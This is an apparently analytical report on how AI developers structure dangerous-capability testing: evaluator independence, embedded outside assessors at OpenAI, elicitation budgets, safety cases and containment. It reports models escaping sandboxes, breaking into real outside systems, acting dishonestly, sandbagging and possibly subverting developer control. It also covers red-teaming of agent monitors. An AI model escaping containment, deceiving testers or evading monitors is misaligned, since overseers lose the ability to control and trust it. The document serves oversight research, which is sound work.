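| Outsiders repeating the capability evaluations | 25% | 50% | 50% (Anthropic) |
| An executive in charge of risk | 0% | 75% | 75% (Anthropic) |
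| A committee that advises on risk | 90% | 10% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| People who can challenge management | 50% | 25% | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) |
| A central department for risk | 0% | 0% | 50% (NVIDIA) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| A board committee for risk | 90% | 25% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |

Microsoft and Anthropic each scored 75% on elicitation, but five companies scored zero because they showed no awareness that their testers should use the methods a real attacker would. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on how often they test, and seven scored that low on whether they account for later improvements such as better scaffolds and fine-tuning. Low scores on these points are worrying whether a company uses one team or two, since without a standard for elicitation, neither arrangement gives testers a requirement to meet.

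On independence, OpenAI had an advisory committee and a board committee but no risk executive, while Anthropic had a risk executive but no standing committee. OpenAI got half marks for challenging management because its leaders can act without the Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance as a whole, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI.

A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75% for governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from banks and power stations, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to analyse some of the risks of AI. If that is right, most companies could make their verdicts more independent fairly soon, without waiting for better elicitation methods.

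These scores measure written commitments. A company could get full marks for promising thorough elicitation and then do it badly, while one that tests well but writes little would score poorly. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to publishing evaluation results. Their scores for Anthropic are also based on a policy that the company has since replaced. The assessment discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's third-place ranking.

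Assessors who count different things rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Neither ranking shows which company's testers would find more in the same model.

### Why the cases don't show which structure finds more

OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026 looks like a natural experiment that compares the structures before and after it. The Hugging Face break-in happened while the Preparedness team was still in place, even by the Financial Times's account. About a week after the team reportedly ended, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. A supporter of integration could cite both events as evidence that the new structure works better.

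OpenAI's new structure had existed for too little time to deserve either credit or blame. The change in reporting lines came within weeks of a new head of safety, a serious security incident and stricter security rules. OpenAI was also testing a much more capable model, and greater hacking ability is easier to recognise. Many of the testers were probably the same people as before, since nobody seems to have lost a job, and they must have begun preparing their tests before August.

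Anthropic's record is just as hard to interpret. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026 and issued four more versions by early July. In that time it also released new models, changed its thresholds and gave the trust more power over outside reviews. If its tests found more dangerous abilities in the autumn than in the spring, any of these changes could be responsible.

Comparing companies is no easier, because there are so few of them and they differ in many ways. OpenAI and Anthropic train different models, use different tests and define dangerous ability differently. Counting the dangerous abilities each company reports would not help. Suppose one company's testers find five of the ten dangerous abilities its models have, while another company's testers find all four that its models have. The first company reports more, so the weaker testers look better.

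A useful measure would be the share of known abilities that each team finds, which requires positive controls. If one structure finds a planted ability 90% of the time and another finds it 70% of the time, a researcher would need about 62 independent campaigns under each structure for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. No company releases that many major models, but it could run that many campaigns on controls, at least for abilities that take few resources to test.

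A company planning a reorganisation could run a small comparison by having its testers search a few control models before the change and similar ones after it, with the same tools and token budgets. Keeping the same staff would help separate the effect of new reporting lines from the effect of new people. None of the companies has published such a comparison.

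## What outside evaluators can and cannot elicit

Outside evaluators work for a different employer than the people who trained the model, and usually have their own schedule, so they are about as separate as testers can be. But they need the developer's permission to test anything the public can't use. How much capability they can elicit therefore depends on their contract as well as their skill.

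### What developers give outside evaluators

To elicit a model's abilities well, an outsider needs a version that doesn't refuse, permission to fine-tune it, access to its written reasoning, computing power, time, and advice on which methods work best with that model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the company supplied for GPT-5. Groups testing biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safety measures. Several other groups could read the model's reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging that isn't apparent from its answers alone. OpenAI also shared selected test results to show evaluators where the new model had improved. By default, though, OpenAI gives outsiders the version meant for the public and provides more only when an evaluation requires it.

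Visible reasoning also helps evaluators catch ordinary under-elicitation. If they can see that a model misread an error message from one of its tools, they can fix the tool and run the task again. Evaluators who see only the failed answer may record that the model lacks the ability.

Computing power is probably the easiest of these needs to meet, because even long runs usually cost little and OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, which can include free use of its models. Some assessors decline the compensation, and no payment depends on the results.

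Outside evaluators have found it harder to get enough time for testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The assessors it named included METR, the British and American government institutes, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Testing both versions would avoid the mismatch that arose with o1. But METR had little time to use its access, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR warned that "higher performance [on benchmarks] is possible with more elicitation effort", and that capability testing before release is not enough on its own to manage risk.

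OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss because, it explained, the infrastructure and expertise are uncommon outside major AI companies. That is probably true, but it leaves the developer in charge of fine-tuning, the method that worked best against sandbagging in the auditing game. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves only after its release.

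Developers also know more about their model than they can pass on in a few days. An interview like the one in METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 can reveal which prompts the company's researchers prefer, but it can't replace months of working with the model.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on September 12. The break-in at Hugging Face had made the limits of outside testing more obvious. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by prompting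 a model.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes what outside evaluators can uncover with deeper access. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had three weeks to test how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. They found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began, which better elicitation on a finished model would not have revealed.

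On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

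*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the details of METR's access. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the training run. It can set its own priorities and run elicitation experiments, within agreed limits on access and resources.

The table compares two of these pilots with two of METR's earlier evaluations.

| Evaluation | Date | Time allowed | Limit on the result |
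|---|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 2025 | Relatively little, by METR's account | More elicitation could raise the scores |
| METR on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Ten working days | Relied mainly on information from Anthropic |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Four months, with six people | OpenAI and Apollo disagree about the scope |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | From early December 2026 | Six weeks | Transluce says its access is not "employee-like" |

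Six people could put in up to 24 person-months over four months, about six times what the outside review of DeepMind's Gemini argument took. That would be enough for Apollo to learn OpenAI's tools, fix failed runs and try again. Transluce's six weeks run through the winter holidays into January.

However, the pilots do little to strengthen null results on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so METR's elicitation experiments test for bad behaviour, not skill in biology. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends similar priorities: monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment. A successful pilot could therefore greatly improve the evidence about what OpenAI's models tend to do without changing its bioweapons tests.

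The same arrangement could be used for dangerous-capability evaluations. In the announcement, OpenAI offers assessors source code, training data, checkpoints and conversations with the responsible engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blue team in the auditing game lacked much of this. An embedded biology team with a helpful-only checkpoint and support from a training engineer might elicit as much capability as OpenAI's own staff could.

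### What the terms fix and what they cost

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning from a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and run some of their own tests. They can also review selected evaluations, many past transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides the devices and workspace, and approves the staff who take part.

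OpenAI's protocols for all four organisations also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. For each kind of term, the table shows which weakness of short outside tests the term can address and how the term can leave evaluators dependent on someone else.

| Term | Weakness it addresses | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| On-site access | Outsiders see a finished model and little of how the company trained or monitored it | The company supplies the workplace and equipment, and can reject staff |
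| Scope that can change during the work | A fixed list of tests leaves no room to follow up a surprise | The company decides whether to grant further access |
| Dispute resolution | An evaluator who is refused access has nowhere to appeal | Appeals go to the company's executives and a committee of its foundation's board |
| Conflict disclosures | Readers can't tell whether a tester has a stake in the result | Evaluators have to report their own conflicts, and the form has to ask about the right ones |
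| Cooling-off periods | A tester may hope to work for the company | The restriction shrinks an already small pool of experienced testers |
| Publication rights | The company can keep an unwelcome result private | Redactions can remove evidence, and time for fixes can delay a report |

Publication terms have improved. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors needed its written approval before publishing anything, and the outputs of its unreleased models counted as confidential information. Apollo says that under the new pilot, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

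A veto can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose outsiders complete ten assessments and four find a serious problem. If the company approves all six clean reports but only half of the critical ones, readers see problems in two of eight reports, or 25%, when the true rate is 40%. A right to redact does less damage, provided evaluators can say what effect the redactions had, as both Apollo and Transluce can.

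Transluce still can't publish results about internal-only models. Its complete findings go to the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so the people overseeing OpenAI could learn of a danger in such a model without the public finding out. That is better than nobody hearing about it, but the gap is serious because much of the concern is about models that companies use before release.

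Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's tests were too weak, because publishing that finding helps attackers much less and might change how people read the company's safety claims.

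Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a test used an outdated scaffold, for example, Apollo would need the scaffold's code or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

These terms fall short of what many evaluators asked for in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18 with more than 100 signatories. They wanted the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, direct contact with its board, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They would allow time-limited redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's agreement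 allows broader redactions, since OpenAI can request the removal of "other non-public information". Transluce's chief executive had signed the letter in a personal capacity, so he presumably accepted the pilot as a first step.

### The dispute over access

Critics objected soon after the announcement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

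This could weaken elicitation as well as oversight, because the person who knows why a model keeps failing with a certain tool may be a junior engineer whom nobody thought to list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A sharper disagreement became public in early December. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

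The word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement, because the published plan had two stages. But the scope matters a great deal for what Apollo can conclude. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
- strong evaluations find no tendency to do so;
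- the model never tried it while staff were using it;
- its reasoning would give it away if it did.

Records from one part of one model's training could support the first claim for that part. They would show almost nothing about what happened when staff used the model. Nightingale also concluded that the access was not enough to assess these claims.

Apollo had already said that the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead on the condition that it could publicly explain the limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, readers might mistake a narrow report for a broad one. But the right doesn't give Apollo more access, and OpenAI can still end up with a reassuring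 report on the one part of training it chose to open.

### Reviewing the company's own evidence

Outsiders can also let the developer do the elicitation and check the developer's methods and reasoning. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss. Over several weeks, the reviewers studied transcripts and details of the fine-tuning and recommended improvements. OpenAI changed its final fine-tuning process as a result, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

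METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in a similar way. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic and METR each revised their documents several times. METR agreed with the overall assessment, and Anthropic acknowledged that the work had sped up some changes in its practices.

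METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. An automated summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur lists two of METR's concerns: that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

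METR also examined Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on private evidence, so readers know which ones they can't check. Anthropic's report was from February, and METR published its review on May 8. At that pace, outside review comes too late to affect decisions about the current model, though it can correct a company's reasoning for the next one.

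In these reviews, METR criticised a case that Anthropic had built. A reviewer can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from a score, and an experienced one can ask whether the testers tried a larger token budget. But if nobody tried a tool, the transcripts won't show what the model could have done with it. The reviewer has to think of the tool and persuade the developer to rerun the test with it.

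Even so, a review can be more useful than a weak independent test. Suppose again that a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability and that the false-alarm rate is 10%. The developer's procedure finds the ability 60% of the time when it is present. The table gives the probability that the model has the ability if every test finds nothing.

| What the outsider does | Probability of danger after null results |
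|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| Runs an independent test that finds the ability 30% of the time | 26% |
| Reviews the method, and the developer corrects half of what it would have missed | 18% |
| Runs an independent test that finds the ability 60% of the time | 16% |

In the third row, the review catches half of the abilities the developer would have missed, which raises the developer's chance of finding the ability from 60% to 80%. Half is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how many a real review would catch. Still, the example suggests that an evaluator with weak access might do better to spend its ten days checking the developer's set-up. This won't work if the developer is dishonest, because a company that hides its strongest results from the public can also hide them from a reviewer. Interviews with employees make this deception harder but not impossible.

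The company can also go without a review. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report. He wants the Trust to request one next time.

### Who counts as independent

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the companies they test. Critics have singled out people at METR for such ties and for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to join METR.

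METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from these companies are well suited to evaluating models. The last point matters for elicitation because someone who has trained large models is more likely to know how to draw out a model's full capabilities.

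The two criticisms concern opposite biases. Testers who want a job at the company have a reason to go easy on it, while those who already believe AI is very dangerous may be too quick to see danger. The first bias is the main worry when an evaluation finds no dangerous capability. An evaluator who expects to find something dangerous is likely to keep looking, which is useful as long as somebody else checks the scoring.

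*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a more detailed criticism by examining AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. One question in the standard is whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. An evaluator who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

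Bak-Coleman gives real examples of evaluators' ties to AI companies. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds that stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the assessment.

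These examples don't show that anyone changed a result. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover a job offer even though the specific question does not. But a checklist is most useful when it covers likely conflicts, and recent and future jobs are obvious ones in a field where staff often move between companies and evaluators. A question about the previous four years would add almost no work for evaluators and, unlike a ban on former employees, would let experienced people continue testing.

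An evaluator's hope of future access is harder to deal with. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the second. It may well report exactly what it finds, but it would have an incentive to please OpenAI even if OpenAI made no threats. OpenAI could weaken that incentive by committing to the second round before the first report is due.

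Government evaluators depend on politicians, although they don't depend on a company for their next contract. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported on November 8 that officials at the American government's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

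The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said that President Trump had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership in the technology.

The centre has other problems that would weaken its testing no matter whom it reported to. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned a few months later. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Until it publishes again, outsiders can't check how hard its staff tried to elicit a model's abilities, or compare the centre's findings with what the developer reported.

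## Sharing the elicitation while keeping the verdict independent

The people best at drawing out a model's abilities usually helped train it, so they have a stake in the result. A company can use their skill without letting them decide what the result means. In a mixed design, capability staff hand over their best methods and scores, safety staff use those methods and add their own tests, and people outside the training team judge the evidence.

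Some parts of this arrangement already exist. The policies METR surveyed typically set conditions for halting development if safeguards fall short. But OpenAI and Anthropic say little in their policies about what the people who train a model must give to the people who test it.

### One evaluation from plan to verdict

Suppose a company sets its capability threshold at completing hacking tasks that would take an expert 20 hours, and wants to know whether a new checkpoint meets it. An internal panel with a few outside members judges whether it does. No one on the panel works on the model or reports to whoever leads its training. Another person, the containment owner, is responsible for keeping the model inside the test environment.

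| Step | What changes hands | Who may object | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Safety staff give the judges the tasks, the elicitation budget and the pass mark for the positive control | Capability staff, if the plan omits a method they use | The judges reject the plan |
| Containment | Testers give the containment owner a list of the tools and network access they want | Security staff | The containment owner refuses to sign |
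| Handover | Capability staff give safety staff the checkpoint, a helpful-only version, scaffolds, prompts, past scores and an engineer's time | Safety staff, if something is missing | Safety staff can't reproduce a known score |
| Positive control | Someone outside both teams supplies models with a planted ability | Either team, if the controls differ too much from the new model | The testers miss the planted ability too often |
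| Elicitation | Both teams give the judges scores, transcripts and a list of methods that failed | Either team, if the other stopped early or the model cheated | The model reaches the threshold, or the containment owner shuts down the test |
| Safeguard test | A red team receives the version that users will get | The people who built the safeguards, if an attack is unrealistic | Too many attacks succeed |
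| Verdict | The judges receive all the results and a written dissent | The dissenter and anyone who ran a test | A judge vetoes the release, or an objection has no answer |

The company should set the elicitation budget before anyone sees a score. The budget might allow 50 million tokens per attempt, five attempts per task, a fixed amount of computing power for fine-tuning, and 20 working days from each team. The testers could stop early if the model reached the threshold, but not because a score looked reassuring. If the score was still climbing when the budget ran out, the judges would record the result as inconclusive. The company would then have to pay for more testing or treat the model as dangerous.

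Safety staff can check the handover by running a harmless, ordinary programming benchmark with the scaffold and prompts they received, then comparing their score with the capability staff's. On a benchmark of 500 tasks where the model scores around 75%, a gap of more than about five points is unlikely to be chance. Such a gap probably means the capability staff forgot to pass on a setting or tool, or withheld it.

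The positive control then measures how reliably the testers find a planted ability. If they find it in 14 fresh campaigns out of 14, the company can be 95% confident that their success rate is at least 80%. Even a team with a true success rate of 95% would meet that standard only about half the time (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49). Allowing one miss in 22 campaigns gives almost the same assurance, and the same team would pass about 70% of the time. At the prices AISI paid for its long hacking runs, 22 campaigns of 71 tasks, with five attempts each, would cost about $78,000 in tokens. Staff time would probably cost more, since the campaigns have to be independent. A company might therefore run the full set a few times a year and do a shorter check for each model.

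Both teams test the new checkpoint only after these checks. Safety staff repeat the capability team's best runs, then try their own scaffold and questions they have kept out of the training process. They also train the model on a few correct demonstrations in case it is sandbagging. Safety staff write the report, and capability staff can attach comments but can't edit it.

### When to test again

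The verdict needs an expiry rule. Suppose the checkpoint can complete four-hour tasks, a fifth of the threshold length. Capability staff will keep improving their scaffolds, and they already measure the gains on ordinary programming work. The rule could require them to tell the safety staff once those gains had together multiplied the length of task the model can complete by about 2.2, the square root of five. At that point, half the safety margin, counted in doublings, would be gone.

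This gives capability staff a defined duty to report, so they don't have to judge whether a new trick is important enough to mention. But it relies on gains in programming carrying over to hacking at roughly the same rate. They may not, so the company would still need tests at fixed intervals and a final check on the release version.

Unexpected behaviour should trigger a new test too. In July 2026, some OpenAI staff were using a model built for long tasks when their use revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access. This is a good reason to give safety staff regular reports from users inside the company.

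### Results before and after safeguards

The judges need results both with and without safeguards, because someone might get around the protections or steal the weights.

Developers have often published results only with safeguards or only without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for FAR.AI, reviews what companies had disclosed about seven AI systems and identifies detailed results of both kinds only for OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but had not published results with safeguards on. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Alibaba had reported basic tests with safeguards for Qwen-2.5. Meta offered a vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

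Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send.

| Model | Correct answers to harmless questions | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
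| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky if judged only by their knowledge scores. o1's compliance rate is similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past its refusals. Bowen and colleagues sorted the models using cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary.

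These models are old, and disclosure has improved in at least some cases. For Astra, OpenAI published both scores from a helpful-only version and the results of attacks on the safeguards. But the two sets of results can come from different checkpoints, as they did for o1. In the mixed design, the judges would ask for both sets from the same checkpoint, or for a rerun showing that the difference between checkpoints didn't matter.

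A comparison can also be too easy for the safeguards. After the July failures, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed low in severity. That is encouraging, but the company had built the safeguards with those failures in mind. The judges would want to see results from situations the builders had never seen. They would also want to know how often users overrode the monitor, since a user can decide that an alarm was false and continue a paused session.

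### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) and usually support a decision to deploy a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes applying the idea earlier, by requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

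When the guidelines came out, OpenAI had just paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes three parts the safety case should cover. The first is alignment training, where staff and automated agents look for flawed training tasks that would reward a model for cheating, and track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second is containment, which includes hardening the sandbox and the systems underneath it, attacking them continually to find weaknesses, and keeping records that nobody can alter. The third is monitoring, with a deadline for responding to each high-priority alert.

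The leaders of a training run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), this responsibility is also part of their performance reviews. A second person then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Finally, several senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run.

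Who writes the dissent matters a great deal. The Chinese phrase that 卜 uses can mean another member of the same team or a member of another team. A colleague on the training team knows which shortcuts the team took, but has the same manager and deadline. Someone from another team has less reason to be polite, but has to learn more about the run. A company could get some of both advantages by assigning someone who didn't work on the run, giving them a few weeks, and requiring an engineer to answer their questions. An embedded assessor could also write the dissent.

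OpenAI makes the leaders of a training run responsible for its safety case, so the people who build the argument are not independent of the run. There is a good reason for this, since these leaders can change the training when they find a problem, while a separate safety department might only be able to complain. But a leader whose performance review suffers after every incident has a reason to look less hard for incidents, unless the company gives credit for finding them.

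The dissent and the vetoes keep judgment of the argument partly independent, though less than the number of vetoes suggests. Judging by their titles, the research head or vice president who reviews a case may also be responsible for the run. OpenAI's head of safety reports to its Vice President of Research and Safety, so two of the vetoes could belong to people in one reporting line. But the risk leaders Constantin lists also report to the head of safety, so an alarming result from one of them should reach someone who can stop the run.

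Two other provisions depend less on executives. First, internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to read the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. Second, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and a newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause every affected run. These automatic pauses may be the most independent part of the guidelines because no leader has to make an unpopular decision, although somebody still has to choose which alerts count as high priority.

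None of the parts that 卜 lists measures dangerous ability, yet the containment a run needs depends on how good the model is at hacking. A sandbox that was adequate for one checkpoint may be too weak for the next, so the safety case for a run should include the latest elicited scores and a margin for what the model will learn before the next test. The capability team's methods are most useful to the people writing the case for producing these scores and estimating that margin.

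### Why containment needs an owner

A dangerous-capability test combines things a company normally keeps apart. Testers take a strong model, remove its refusals, give it attack tools and tell it to break into something. Because restrictions lower the score, they also have a reason to want more tools and wider network access. Sharing elicitation increases the risk, because better methods produce a more effective attacker. When two teams use one test environment, each may also assume the other has checked the network.

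The containment owner should therefore be someone whose success does not depend on the score and who can shut down the test without the testers' agreement. Several incidents in 2026 show what can happen when containment fails.

In July, OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills when they attacked systems at Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. OpenAI was running the test, so it was responsible for containing the models. The changes OpenAI says it made afterwards suggest where it saw weaknesses. They include stronger isolation for research work, more monitoring when models use tools in training and evaluations, and clearer rules for when to escalate concerns. Unclear escalation rules are an organisational problem, but they can affect one team as easily as two.

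Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives two causes. The instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The misconfiguration was a containment failure, but that term doesn't identify who should have checked the connection before the test began.

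The UK AI Security Institute, a separate organisation from the model's developer, ran the July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Containment was presumably the institute's job, unless its agreement with Anthropic divided the work differently. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

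The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. A warning in the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a closed network.

The reported causes of these incidents are open connections, weak isolation and the models' own conduct. None of them involves whether capability and safety staff were separate. The incidents happened both at a developer testing its own models and at a government institute testing someone else's, so using a separate tester doesn't guarantee containment. There are too few cases, and too little information about how many tests went well, to tell which arrangement is safer.

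OpenAI has since published more about its controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, which divides them between research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training takes place without an internet connection, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research work, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

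Those 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. If staff still have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, as they did in August, deciding could take about 50 times as long as stopping. During a hacking test, the containment owner should be able to stop the model first and investigate afterwards, since a false alarm usually means losing a run.

Strict containment can weaken elicitation. A tester who cuts off the internet, for example, loses the web browsing that helped gpt-oss in biology, though a stored copy of relevant pages can partly replace it. The judges should know which tools the testers had to leave out, and allow a larger safety margin if a missing tool might have made a difference.

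### Objections to the mixed design

If safety staff use the capability team's scaffold, its gaps affect both teams' results, so a second null result adds less evidence than it seems to. Running their own tests as well reduces this problem by an unknown amount. A company could measure how much the teams' misses overlap by planting abilities in control models and recording which ones each team fails to find. Suppose each team misses 10 abilities out of 50. If the misses were unrelated, the teams would have about two in common (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they had eight in common, the safety staff would need more varied methods. Someone outside both teams should choose what to plant, because testers would tend to pick abilities they know how to find.

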